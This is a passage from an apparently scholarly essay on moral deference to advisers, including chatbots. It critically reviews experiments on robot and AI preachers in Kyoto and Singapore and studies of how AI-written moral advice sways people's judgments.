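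Suppose a bookkeeper discovers that her cousin is stealing from the shop where they both work, and asks her pastor whether she must tell the owner. She has to weigh honesty towards her employer, loyalty to her cousin and the welfare of his children. The pastor may judge these better than she can, since he is less involved and has probably seen similar cases. But if he is anxious to spare his church a scandal, he is biased too, and he may know little about employment law. He could therefore pass Raz's test on whether she should report the theft but fail it on how. She has some interest in making up her own mind, but the owner is losing money, so getting the answer right matters more here. If the pastor passes, she should act on his answer without weighing the reasons again, unless she learns something he didn't know, such as that her cousin has already confessed.

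If she asks a chatbot instead, it has no friends in the congregation and may have more information about employment law. But it has only what she types to go on and has never met her cousin, so it cannot tell whether her account is fair. It might pass the test on the law and on what her options are, but showing that it would weigh loyalty against honesty better than she would requires separate evidence. Raz's claim about replacement is even harder to satisfy. An answer can replace her reasons only if it took them into account, and if she gets a different answer after rewording the question, she has no settled directive to follow.

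The pastor and the chatbot might only offer advice, which she could add to her other reasons. Dowding thinks people usually want only advice on moral matters and follow moral authorities only as far as the guidance fits their own judgment. If so, hardly anyone lets an adviser's judgment replace their own reasons in Raz's sense. Enoch's narrator is an exception, because he votes against a war that he still believes is justified.

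### What could count as evidence of reliability

Like Hills, McGrath thinks that moral experts are hard to identify, according to Bio(un)ethical's *Are there moral experts*. Anyone can check a weather forecast by looking out of the window, but in a passage that Sliwa quotes, McGrath argues that checking someone's moral judgment requires moral reasoning of one's own. Sliwa replies that nobody can check a mathematician without doing mathematics or trusting someone who has. The lack of an independent check also casts as much doubt on a person's own judgment as on an adviser's. This reply removes an objection specific to moral advisers, but it doesn't show how to identify a good one.

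Howell suggests two ways to decide whether a moral adviser is reliable. People can test the adviser on moral questions they are able to judge and then defer on others, or they can rely on someone else's word, as they do with scientists. A churchgoer can do both with a pastor she has known for years. She has heard his opinions on other families' troubles and seen how some of those troubles turned out, and she knows people who vouch for him.

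Users could test a chatbot's moral judgment on questions that hardly anyone disputes. Failure would be strong evidence against relying on it, but success would be little evidence of how it handles hard cases, since its training texts contain the standard answers. Users could also give it the same case in different words or with the names swapped. If its verdict changes, at least one answer is wrong, though consistent answers may all be wrong.

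Enoch's example suggests a better test, in which researchers record a chatbot's advice and ask users months later, when they are calmer, whether they endorse it. The later judgment has to be independent of the chatbot, and someone who has consulted it every week may have absorbed its outlook. Even this test would not settle a question that divides thoughtful people, such as whether eating meat is wrong. On such questions, these tests could at most justify treating a chatbot's answer as an opinion worth considering.

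### Whether an adviser must stand behind its words

Some philosophers think reliability is not enough to justify moral deference. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Robert Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that moral authority is personal. It requires someone who can stand behind their words, and the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. "You should forgive your father" means more from a woman who forgave her own than from someone who has never had anything to forgive. On this view, a machine cannot have moral authority because it has no life that could give its words this force.

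One reply is that people often take good advice from sources they know nothing about, such as an anonymous letter. Another is that some moral authority belongs to institutions. Dowding points out that hospital ethics committees get their authority from their legal position and their knowledge of rules and precedents, and that their members don't have to have led exemplary lives. A hospital could in principle give a machine a limited role of this kind, as long as people were accountable for its decisions and patients could appeal them.

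Neither reply shows that a machine could have the authority of the woman who forgave her father. A company can compensate a user for harmful advice, but compensating someone is not the same as meaning what one says. Sparrow's argument therefore applies most strongly to advice that gets its force from the adviser's experience. It is a weaker reason to ignore a machine's answer about what is fair.

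### Advisers that apply the user's own values

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2018) defend an AI adviser that works from values its user has chosen. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, describe how it would work. The user selects a moral framework, and the system gathers relevant facts, recommends actions that fit the framework and warns the user about biases. Moral experts set limits in advance so that nobody can program it to give immoral advice. For example, a man who wants his donations to relieve as much suffering as possible might learn from it that the charity whose advertisement moved him does less good than another.

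Howell's paper offers some support for this design. A priest can act as a "moral calculator", helping a parishioner weigh honesty against honouring her parents when she already values both. Howell calls this derivative deference and finds it less troubling than foundational deference, in which she takes on a value that does not come from any she already has.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai object that such an adviser gives users little reason to question the values they start with. People already tend to think their own values are better than other people's, and may feel that their moral work is done once they have set up the system. The experts' limits would exclude the worst frameworks, but would also add values the user did not choose. Few people have ranked their values precisely, either. If the bookkeeper tells the system that she values honesty and family loyalty, it still has to decide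 which matters more when they conflict, so it would supply part of her morality while appearing only to apply it.

### Authority machines and inspiration machines

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai want advisers to help people reach their own conclusions. They imagine two friends deciding whether to go for a walk. One can tell the other that it is raining, or point at the window so she can see for herself. Similarly, an "authority machine" tells its user to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, while an "inspiration machine" asks why someone might choose it. They favour a "Socratic" adviser, which Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020. It asks for reasons, supplies missing facts and points out contradictions, but leaves the verdict to the user.

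Such a machine would not need a commitment to truth, since people can learn even from a remark nobody meant seriously. In one of the paper's examples, a biologist hears a colleague's running joke that she has botched her statistics, thinks back over her draft and finds a real mistake.

However, questions can also imply verdicts. "Are you sure you want to order steak?" leaves little doubt that the right answer is no. The authors acknowledge this and say that much depends on how users regard the machine. Users must take it seriously enough to think about its questions, but not so seriously that they look for instructions in them.

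Sliwa's engaged couple present a harder problem, because an invitation to reflect further may help them rationalise what they want. The case for inspiration machines also depends on what an adviser is for. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motives, so a machine that only gets people to act rightly does not count. The shop's owner would probably care more about whether the bookkeeper reports the theft than about whether she becomes a better person. Inspiration machines make most sense when a user has time to think and her own interests are unlikely to mislead her. In an emergency, a clear answer from a reliable source is better.

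Advisers can both give verdicts and ask questions. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can provide moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than merely deferential. A chatbot might offer cooperative testimony by giving a verdict, explaining it and answering objections.

### Moral deskilling as a hypothesis

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2015) warns that people who hand moral problems to technology may lose the ability to solve them, which she calls moral deskilling. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai support the idea by comparing it with navigation, where habitual use of GPS has been linked to poorer spatial memory. But they also mention professional Go players, who improved after studying how AI plays. Moral reasoning could follow either pattern, so moral deskilling is still a hypothesis.

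To test the hypothesis, researchers could randomly assign people to spend several months with an AI adviser that gives bare verdicts, an AI adviser that asks questions, a human adviser, or no adviser. They would then take the advisers away and give everyone unfamiliar dilemmas. They could base their measures on Hills's six abilities, for example by testing whether participants can explain a verdict and apply the same reason to a similar case. If the hypothesis is right, people who received bare verdicts should get worse at these tasks over time compared with those who had no adviser. Including human advisers would show whether AI advisers are any worse than human ones.

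Finding that heavy users of chatbots reason badly would not show that chatbot use is the cause, because people who struggle with moral decisions may ask for more advice. Tests that ask participants to explain their judgments would underrate people like Ursula, so researchers would also need to look at how participants behave.

### Deference to clergy and teachers

One objection to these worries is that people have always deferred to clergy and teachers, and most still learned to think about right and wrong. Howell replies that parents also shape children's feelings and habits, and would be disappointed if a grown son still thought lying was wrong only because they had said so. Good teachers likewise try to make themselves unnecessary. A chatbot could be designed to do the same, but a company that earns money from regular use has a reason not to design it that way.

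People have long deferred to moral authorities, including clergy who defended slavery, so the practice's long history doesn't justify it. *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva, 2022) gives a reason for caution about deferring to humans as well as to AI. As Landes, Voinea and Uszkai summarise it, people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment, because communities correct their mistakes by having many people think about them. Someone who always defers benefits from this shared work without contributing to it.

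### When deference is undue

These arguments suggest several signs that deference to a person or machine has become undue:

- The person has no good evidence that the adviser does better on this kind of question than she would alone.
- Competent advisers disagree, and she has no particular reason to trust this one.
- The answer relies on values she rejects, or ranks her values in a way she has never accepted.
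- Someone could be seriously harmed, nobody answers for the advice, and she could have asked someone who does.
- She would keep following the adviser even if it contradicted itself or recommended something plainly cruel.

The first is the most important, but it depends on the alternatives. The man beside the lake should listen to almost anyone who tells him to save the child. The higher the stakes, the more evidence a person should want before following an adviser against her own considered judgment, if she has time to look for it. Losing a chance to practise moral reasoning does not make a single act of deference unjustified, but it is a good reason not to defer habitually.

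By these criteria, to show that people deferred too much to a chatbot, an experiment has to establish what they knew about it and how well they would have judged without it, as well as how many followed its advice. The woman caring for her father could reasonably accept a chatbot's claim that exhausted carers make more mistakes with medicines, if she has found it accurate on medical matters. She would defer too much if she accepted, because of one unexplained answer, that she no longer owed him any care.

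## Experiments with robot and AI preachers

Sparrow's argument that moral authority depends on the speaker's life is about whether machines deserve such authority. Jackson and colleagues tested whether worshippers react to machines as if that argument were right, running two studies in temples and one online. Their work remains the main experimental evidence on machine preachers.

### Credibility-enhancing displays

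People learn much of what they believe from others, so they are vulnerable to speakers who say things they don't believe. In 2009 Joseph Henrich proposed that listeners protect themselves by watching what speakers do. Someone who says that a blue mushroom is safe may be lying, but if she eats it she is probably sincere. Eating the mushroom is a credibility-enhancing display. Clergy give such displays when they fast, remain celibate or go on long pilgrimages. *The In-Credible Robot Priest and the Limits of Robot Workers*, a Scientific American opinion article by researchers about their own studies, adds a secular example, Greta Thunberg's journey by boat to a United Nations climate summit in 2019.

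Earlier support for the theory in religion came mostly from surveys. People who grew up around adults who practised what they preached were more likely to be religious later, and if they lost their faith, they had kept it for longer than others who lost theirs. But such adults also tend to run religious households and pressure their children to believe, and these influences are hard to separate in surveys. Researchers cannot easily make a real priest more or less sincere. A robot preacher gave Jackson and colleagues a practical and ethical way to vary the preacher's credibility in a working temple.

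According to the theory, a machine should fail as a preacher for two reasons. It has no beliefs, so its actions can't be evidence of belief. It also feels no loss, so a robot that never marries has given up nothing. The prediction holds as long as worshippers see machines this way, and earlier research had found that people think robots have less of a mind than humans do, and especially less ability to feel. The researchers therefore expected people to find robot preachers less credible and to feel less committed to their religion after hearing one.

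### Mindar and the human preachers in Kyoto

At the Kodaiji temple, the robot Mindar and the human preachers gave sermons in adjacent buildings. For six weeks during the pandemic, research assistants stood outside the two exits and surveyed 422 visitors, none of whom had heard both kinds of preacher. The researchers excluded 24 people who had come specially to see Mindar, leaving 398. Each visitor rated both the robot and the human priest from 1 to 5 on four statements, such as "acts as a good religious role model." Visitors also received 1,000 yen, about eight dollars, and could donate any part of it to the temple.

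The human preacher did modestly better than the robot Mindar on both credibility and donations. Visitors gave the human an average credibility rating of 3.51 and Mindar 3.12, which was slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Of those who heard the human, 80 percent donated, compared with 68 percent of those who heard Mindar.

The visitors chose which building to enter, however, and the two audiences differed from the start. In Mindar's audience, 39 percent believed in God, compared with 62 percent of the human preachers' audience. Even when the researchers adjusted for belief in God, views of God, belief in karma and earlier donations, the odds of donating were about 44 percent lower after Mindar's sermon, with a plausible range of 7 to 66 percent. These adjustments could not account for differences that the questionnaire missed. For example, people who entered the robot's hall out of curiosity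 may have felt less attached to the temple.

The figures for earlier donations are also puzzling. The paper reports that 64 percent of the sample had already given money during their visit, but gives shares of 26 percent for Mindar's audience and 44 percent for the other audience, which cannot average 64 percent. The figures would be consistent if 26 and 44 percent were the shares who had not yet given. In that case, a larger share of Mindar's audience had donated before the survey.

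The sermons also differed. Mindar gave a fixed sermon with sound and light effects, while the human preachers varied theirs and used no effects, so a visitor who gave nothing may have disliked the content or the effects. The Scientific American article describes the comparison group as visitors who had not watched Mindar, without mentioning that they had heard a human preach. If some of them had heard no sermon, the study would partly compare a robot's sermon with none. However, the paper, which is more detailed, explicitly states that they had heard one.

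Other results give the credibility explanation mixed support. Hearing Mindar made no detectable difference to whether people gave away the whole 1,000 yen, which 31 percent of the sample did. Among visitors who rated human preachers well above average, the odds of donating were 77 percent lower after Mindar's sermon, while among those who rated them well below average there was almost no difference. This fits the theory, since a robot is a worse substitute for a priest people admire. But the theory also implies that hearing Mindar should have affected visitors less if they found it credible, and the researchers found no sign of that.

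Jackson and colleagues also considered whether a robot might discourage giving by making the temple look rich or its monks look lazy. In a small online test reported in their supplement, reading about Mindar changed neither impression among 100 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. People reading a paragraph at home may react differently from people standing in the temple, but the result makes these explanations less likely.

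### The same sermon in Singapore

The second study dealt with the most obvious weaknesses of the first. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, either a human or a robot delivered the same passages from the *Tao Te Ching*, the central text of Taoism. The robot was a humanoid called Pepper, according to the science magazine Cosmos. The researchers randomly assigned one preacher to each day and surveyed 239 visitors over two weeks, paying each five Singapore dollars. They had hoped to survey 400, but pandemic rules allowed only five people into the temple at a time.

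Visitors rated the robot's credibility 1.15 points lower than the human's on the same five-point scale, a much larger gap than in Kyoto. They also rated the temple 0.80 points lower on days when it used the robot. Those who heard the robot gave about 27 percent less money on average and were slightly less willing to pass on the sermon's message. Eighteen percent of them agreed to hand out flyers for the temple, compared with 30 percent of those who heard the human.

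Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence than the Kyoto study, but Jackson and colleagues assigned days rather than people, and a two-week study has at most fourteen days. Visitors on the same day share the weather, the crowd and the preacher's performance, and some may come together, so their answers are not fully independent. The analysis treated them as if they were, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Day-to-day variation is unlikely to explain a gap in credibility of more than a point. It could more easily explain the result on passing on the message, which only just reached statistical significance. The researchers had not registered their analyses of the flyers or the message in advance, and an assistant had laid out the answer scale for the message backwards. The donation result is more reliable in both respects.

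The questions about passing on the sermon matter most for moral authority, because one of them asked whether visitors would teach its message to their children or other relatives, which people would hardly do with a message they rejected. On these questions, the robot scored only a quarter of a point lower than the human preacher on a five-point scale. Visitors thought only slightly less of the message when the robot delivered it, although they thought far less of the robot itself than of the human preacher.

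The researchers then used mediation analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how much of the robot's effect could be explained by changes in credibility. Lower credibility of the temple statistically accounted for part of the drop in all three outcomes. Lower credibility of the preacher did so for flyers and message-sharing but not for donations, perhaps because the money went to the temple. The two kinds of credibility also seemed to have separate effects, so visitors apparently did not blame the temple because they had decided the robot was a fraud. Some may have thought of the robot as mere equipment and judged only the people who had chosen it.

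Mediation analysis cannot establish that low credibility caused the smaller donations. The researchers varied the preacher and then measured both credibility and giving in the same survey. Something they didn't measure, such as annoyance at the robot's voice, could have lowered both. A drop in donations also remained after they accounted for credibility, which suggests that other things discouraged people from giving.

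### One sermon with two labels

The third study did not use a robot. Jackson and colleagues asked 274 American Christians to read a short sermon on a screen. They first told some participants that a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had. Jackson had actually written it, so that nobody could find the original online. Participants imagined hearing the sermon at their own place of worship and then rated how committed they would feel to their church and their Christian identity. They also rated the author.

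| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Author has a mind | 8.57 | 3.28 |
| Author is credible | 7.55 | 4.40 |
| Author is likable | 7.65 | 4.13 |
| Reader's religious commitment | 6.41 | 5.41 |

Since the words were identical and readers had no voice or body to judge, the label alone must have caused these differences. The experiment rules out poor delivery as the whole explanation, which neither temple study could do. The gap in commitment was much smaller than the gaps in how readers saw the author. It also seemed to depend on question order, at 1.46 points when readers rated their commitment first and 0.44 when they rated the author first, though this difference could be chance. How people imagine they would feel in church is also weak evidence of how they would act there.

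The researchers proposed that readers credit an AI with less mind, so they find it less credible and likable, and therefore feel less committed. The ratings fit this explanation, as do supplementary analyses in which readers who saw AI as more humanlike penalised the AI author less. In Singapore, the credibility gap between robot and human was also smaller among visitors who credited robots with more mind (0.84 points) than among those who credited them with less (1.48 points).

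The measure of mind was crude, however. It used two statements, one about whether the author could think and plan and the other about whether the author could feel hunger and thirst. Anyone who had read the label would say that an AI does not get hungry, so a gap of more than five points partly shows that readers remembered the label.

Jackson and colleagues doubt that any design could make robots as credible as human clergy while people see less mind in them. Even the participants who humanised machines the most rated robots below humans. But the online experiment predates ChatGPT. If the researchers are right, and people who have since spent hours talking with chatbots see more mind in them, the credibility gap should have shrunk. Repeating the experiment today would be inexpensive and might produce a different result.

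### Did credibility cause the effect?

All three studies found that people rate machine preachers as less credible than human ones. It is harder to establish whether a lack of credibility-enhancing displays is the reason, partly because of how the researchers measured credibility. Participants rated statements about whether the preacher believes the message, or treats others fairly for religious reasons. Someone who thinks robots have no beliefs has to give a robot low ratings, whatever she thinks of its sermon, so some of the credibility gap results from the wording of the statements.

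None of the studies varied how much a preacher had sacrificed. Readers in the online experiment knew only that the human author was a preacher, yet they rated the author's credibility at 7.55 out of 10 on average. They presumably assumed that preachers live by their faith, but they may also have just preferred a human. A better test would compare an AI author with a pastor who gave up a well-paid career for a poor parish and a freelance writer who produces sermons for a fee. If readers respond to displays of sacrifice rather than to the author being human, they should treat the freelancer much like the AI.

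Another possibility is that people mark down anything labelled as AI-made. The Scientific American article notes that people are less likely to believe news headlines produced by AI. Credibility-enhancing displays cannot easily explain that result, because headline writers rarely make personal sacrifices to show that they believe what they write. An experiment that labelled both a sermon and a guide to pruning roses as written by AI would show whether the penalty is larger for religious writing. Without such an experiment, the claim that religion is unusually resistant to automation goes beyond the evidence.

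The results on who stopped giving are also odd for a theory of commitment, and the researchers call them a puzzle. In both temples, the robot seemed to affect people who would have given a little, while those willing to give nearly everything did so whichever preacher they heard. The researchers suggest that watching a committed priest may matter most to moderate believers, while devout believers draw their commitment from taking part in rites. If so, a robot would do the most harm among people whose attachment is already weak, which might matter to a temple hoping to attract the young.

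The sermons gave little opportunity to observe moral deference. The one in the online experiment praised the power of God but did not tell listeners what to do. The *Tao Te Ching* passages present water as a model of goodness because it nourishes everything and competes with nothing, but they do not resolve any dilemma. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people adopt the moral values that robots preach. They measured loyalty to a temple or church, and someone can feel less loyal to the institution after a service while still accepting the sermon.

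### AI-written sermons and pastoral messages

No replication of the three studies appears to have been published, and controlled experiments with AI-written prayers or pastoral replies are scarce. The nearest comparison is a study of Islamic guidance, *Blind Faith?* (2025), in which Alam, Abdulhai and Salehi showed Muslim users answers to religious questions from AI systems and from scholars without revealing the source of each. According to *A Human-Centered Evaluation of AI-Generated Guidance* (Al-Turki, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2026), users preferred the AI answers 81 percent of the time, although they said they trusted scholars. Experts who assessed the AI answers found serious problems with their quality.

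This result is compatible with the online sermon experiment, in which readers preferred the human when identical text carried different labels. In *Blind Faith?*, the texts differed and had no labels, and users preferred the AI's. A machine can therefore write religious text that people like but still have little standing as its author. Users in *Blind Faith?* did not know they were reading a machine's answers, so they were not deferring to it, but their preference shows a different danger. People who cannot tell a sound religious answer from a flawed one may choose the flawed one because it reads better, and a label would at least warn them to check. Al-Turki and colleagues describe similar findings in law, where people in one experiment were more willing to act on a chatbot's advice than a lawyer's when they did not know the source.

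Real services mix human and machine work in ways these experiments did not cover. Perera and Athukorala (2025), in *AI in the House of God*, analysed thousands of public comments on YouTube videos of such services, including an AI-generated sermon in Germany and a Sunday service that a Texas church created with AI. Such comments can show what viewers object to, but not how they would have reacted if a pastor had written the same service. People who comment on videos are also rarely typical of a congregation.

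Pastors who draft sermons with AI and deliver them in person are probably a more important case than robot preachers. In Salon's *Holy ghostwriter* (2025), some pastors said that effort distinguishes ethical from unethical use, and that a congregation can easily sense when something is missing. The first claim fits the theory of credibility-enhancing displays rather well. Hours of preparation are a sacrifice, though a small one compared with celibacy, and a pastor who skips them gives the congregation one less reason to think the message matters. The second claim is doubtful because users in *Blind Faith?* failed to notice much larger defects. Congregations may react mainly to learning that a machine wrote the sermon. Researchers could test this by having one pastor deliver the same sermon to several congregations and disclosing a different amount of AI help to each.

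Learning that AI wrote a text probably affects how people receive pastoral messages more than sermons. Someone who receives a condolence note wants to know that the sender cares, and the wording matters largely as evidence of that. *The illusion of empathy* defines authenticity as a match between what a person feels and what they express, and argues that people expect it most in moments such as health crises. AI can imitate the signs of authenticity, but the impression can collapse quickly. A widow who discovers that a chatbot wrote her pastor's letter may lose whatever comfort it gave her, though every sentence in it is still true. If she had only asked the pastor which psalms are usual at a funeral, learning that the answer came from a chatbot would hardly matter.

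Thinking about religion can make people more receptive to AI advice outside religious settings. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes experiments in which researchers prompted a random half of participants to think about God. Some wrote about what God meant to them, and others heard religious music in a dental clinic's waiting room. They were then more likely to accept AI recommendations on matters such as financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners. Cutright, one of the researchers, got the idea after noticing that people see both religion and AI as diminishing the role of humans. Choosing a dental treatment is a practical matter, so the experiments don't show that religious people defer to AI on right and wrong. But they make it unlikely that a general religious aversion to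 machines explains what happened in the temples.

### Automation and religious decline

Several of the same researchers also asked whether machines weaken religion without preaching. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of about two million people in 68 countries with figures on industrial robots from 2006 to 2019. The share of people who called religion important in their daily lives fell by about 3 percent per decade in countries with many robots, but barely changed in countries with few. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for national wealth, access to electricity and mobile phone use. Across 110 metropolitan areas in the United States, religion also declined faster where the number of robots grew faster.

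Data on individuals showed the same pattern. In a survey that followed tens of thousands of New Zealanders between 2009 and 2020, people whose jobs involved more exposure to AI were less likely to believe in God. The association was far weaker when the researchers compared each person with themselves over time, with an odds ratio of 0.98, where 1 would mean no association. The researchers also had no direct measure of exposure to AI, so they used the importance of programming in each occupation, although many programmers in 2012 never worked with AI. A smaller study measured exposure directly among 238 employees, most of them Muslim, at an Indonesian factory that was introducing AI. Those with more exposure later reported less religious feeling and practice, after adjusting for how religious they had been at the start, but the study lasted only three weeks.

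Only the last study in the paper was an experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances in AI or three in other sciences, and asked how much each advance strengthened or weakened their religious conviction. Readers in the AI group reported less conviction, and the difference was largest among religious participants. The AI group was also less likely to associate the advances with the laws of nature, which statistically accounted for the effect. Asking people whether a news item has weakened their faith may lead them to give the answer they think the researchers want. The experiment also did not test whether any change lasted.

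Jackson and colleagues argue that people partly use religion to get help with problems beyond human ability, such as illness or a failed harvest, and need it less when machines seem able to solve them. This explanation doesn't depend on the credibility of preachers, and it applies even to machines with no moral authority, such as factory robots that weld car doors. They accept that religion may endure as a source of moral guidance, since people generally dislike machines making moral decisions. The paper is therefore weak evidence about robot clergy, and its title is too strong for its mostly correlational data. It does support an idea relevant to Weber's account, that people can see AI as having almost supernatural powers. After a day-long seminar on AI, 76 business executives were more convinced that the technology gives humans "superhuman" abilities.

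### Which kind of authority the preachers lacked

The preacher studies are most relevant to personal charisma, since credibility-enhancing displays are one way that holy people earn it. Participants in the online experiment also rated the AI author 3.87 points less "charismatic" than the human on a ten-point scale. They probably took the word to mean charm rather than Weber's gift of grace, since their ratings of charisma and likability were almost identical.

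But the charisma of office could explain the results equally well. A human preacher at a temple usually holds a religious post, and the robot in Singapore had no recognisable office. Visitors may have reacted to the absence of the priest's vows or of his position, and an experiment that replaces a priest with a robot removes both at once. To separate them, researchers would need to compare a robot that a religious body has formally commissioned, the same robot without a commission, an ordained preacher and a devout lay preacher. If office matters most, the commissioned robot should do almost as well as the ordained preacher. If personal sacrifice matters most, the commission should help the robot little, and the lay preacher should do well without one.

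Visitors rated Mindar below the human preachers even though it had traditional authority behind it, reciting a familiar scripture inside a temple more than 400 years old. Its rating might have been even lower without the temple's backing, but nobody tested this. The Singapore temple lost credibility when it used a robot, so an institution that lends its standing to a machine may lose some of it.

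The studies show little about the kind of charisma that comes from seeming to know everything. Mindar cannot answer questions, so visitors had no chance to be impressed by its knowledge. They might judge a robot that converses, such as Buddharoid, more as an adviser than as a priest. The religious Americans whom Zheng and colleagues surveyed may see chatbots the same way.

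## Experiments with moral advice from chatbots

The sermons in the preacher experiments gave listeners almost nothing to decide, but in experiments on moral advice, people read a dilemma, learn what an adviser recommends and say what should be done. Researchers can then compare what people think of an adviser with how much the advice changes their judgments. In several experiments, people trusted a human adviser more than a machine, but the machine's advice seemed to change their judgments about as much.

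Most of these experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which came out between 2022 and 2024, so the ratings below show how people received earlier chatbots.

### Ratings when people don't know the source

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 286 American adults to compare ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an act was or was not wrong. A university student had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. Before learning that a machine was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. After being told that a computer had written one passage in each pair, they identified it more often than chance, possibly because the computer's passages seemed better.

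Outperforming introductory philosophy students is a modest achievement, even though the researchers used the best answers from a group of 68. Dillion and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by comparing GPT-4o with the ethics columnist of *The New York Times*. Landes and colleagues report that people rated the model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than the columnist's.

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a 2025 reply to the GPT-4 experiment, attributes the high ratings to style. This is plausible given one pair of passages, which both condemn a man who robs a passer-by at gunpoint to pay for drugs. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent, hard-working person, while GPT-4 wrote of a violation of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy." The reasons are similar, but GPT-4's passage sounds more educated. GPT-4's passages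 were also about a quarter longer on average. Researchers could measure the effect of style by having a model rewrite the students' passages without changing their reasons. Even if style explains the whole gap, it still matters for perceived moral authority, because anyone who asks a chatbot for advice gets the style along with the reasons.

### Ratings when people know or guess the source

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found that people agreed less overall with moral justifications they believed came from AI, regardless of who had written them. Its 153 participants read justifications for various choices, guessed whether a human or a GPT-3.5 model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64 percent of the time with the older of two models and 71 percent with the newer. In the most troubling dilemmas, such as whether to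 push a man off a bridge to save five others, they agreed more with the newer model's answers than with human ones.

These beliefs were the participants' own guesses, so causation could run in either direction. Someone might reject an answer because she thinks a machine wrote it, or dislike the answer and then infer that a machine wrote it. Length, typing errors and the use of "I" influenced guesses about the source but were not themselves associated with agreement. Style may therefore affect agreement partly by making a text seem human or machine-made.

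*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning participants to hear from human or AI advisers. In the first of its four studies, 1,008 people in Britain considered dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group of people in hiding. The human and AI advisers gave identical recommendations with identical one-sentence justifications. Participants trusted the AI less and were less willing to rely on it for other issues. They also said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice, so having followed a chatbot's advice may be a weaker excuse than having followed a person's.

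Even when participants thought the advice was right, they were less confident that they would agree with the adviser's next answer if the adviser was an AI than if it was a human. Across the four studies, people also expected AI to give utilitarian advice, meaning advice that aims at the best overall result even at one person's expense. They distrusted both human and AI advisers who gave such advice, especially when it involved using someone's death as the means of saving others. Some of the distrust of AI may therefore come from what people expect it to recommend. However, the first study asked participants for their own verdict only before they saw the advice, so it measured trust but not whether the advice changed their minds.

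### The same advice from a philosopher and a chatbot

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a human adviser. According to Myers and Everett, people found pushing someone off a bridge more or less acceptable depending on the advice, and the attribution made no difference.

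Hardly anyone will ever have to make that choice, so Landes and colleagues used everyday conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others. In one, somebody has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. In their first study, 189 people in Britain read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice, and marked what the person should do on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one). GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from ChatGPT and others from "Frederick Shields," a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Each participant received only selfish or only altruistic advice.

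People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants considered Shields more reliable than ChatGPT, and more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic, but he was not detectably more persuasive.

The study was too small to establish on its own that the two advisers were equally persuasive. The estimated difference between them was only about 2 points, but the margin of error was about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself. The failure to detect a difference is more credible because Krügel and colleagues had found the same pattern with a very different dilemma.

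### An adviser with an absurd record

The second study tested whether a bad record makes an adviser less persuasive. Landes and colleagues told 490 people that they were helping to test an experimental system called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. Participants first answered several dilemmas on their own. They then asked AdviceAI two questions of their own about problems someone might face, and read its advice on one of the dilemmas. Finally, they answered either the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car again, this time with AdviceAI's recommendation.

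Until that last step, AdviceAI gave sensible advice to half of the participants and useless advice to the other half. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who were not doing their share of a group project, the useless version recommended daily "interpretive dance sessions" and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the quality of the sensible version 38 and the useless version −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. The final recommendation was always coherent and came from the same set of texts in both groups.

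Selfish advice shifted answers by about 18 points whether the adviser had a bad record or a sensible one, with no detectable difference between the two. Given the margin of error, the sensible adviser could have been a little more persuasive, but not much more, so this is firmer evidence than the comparison with the philosopher.

Participants' average rating of the useless adviser's quality rose from −33 to about 1 as soon as it gave a coherent answer, which complicates the findings. It still trailed the sensible adviser by 30 points, and participants were less willing to follow it in future, but some may have decided that it had improved. Landes and colleagues had also chosen the two dilemmas in which AI advice had most clearly moved people in the first study, so the size of the shifts does not show how persuasive chatbots are on moral questions in general.

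### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

If neither the adviser's identity nor its record explains the influence, people may have found the reasons convincing. The third study tested this with 663 people, who all dealt with a sensible AdviceAI and then received selfish advice. One group read the same reasons as before, for example that the extra $100 could pay for education. Another read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral retelling of the dilemma to keep the messages equally long. The last group read ridiculous reasons, including a warning that laptops may become sentient and resent being sold for too little.

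The estimates from the second and third studies work out roughly as follows, in points on the 100-point slider.

| Study | What participants received | Average shift in their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Selfish advice from an adviser with a sensible record | 18 towards selfish |
| Second | Selfish advice from an adviser with an absurd record | 18 towards selfish |
| Second | Altruistic advice from an adviser with a sensible record | 6 towards altruistic |
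| Second | Altruistic advice from an adviser with an absurd record | 11 towards altruistic |
| Third | Selfish advice with good reasons | 10 towards selfish |
| Third | Selfish advice with no reasons | 7 towards selfish |
| Third | Selfish advice with absurd reasons | 7 towards altruistic |

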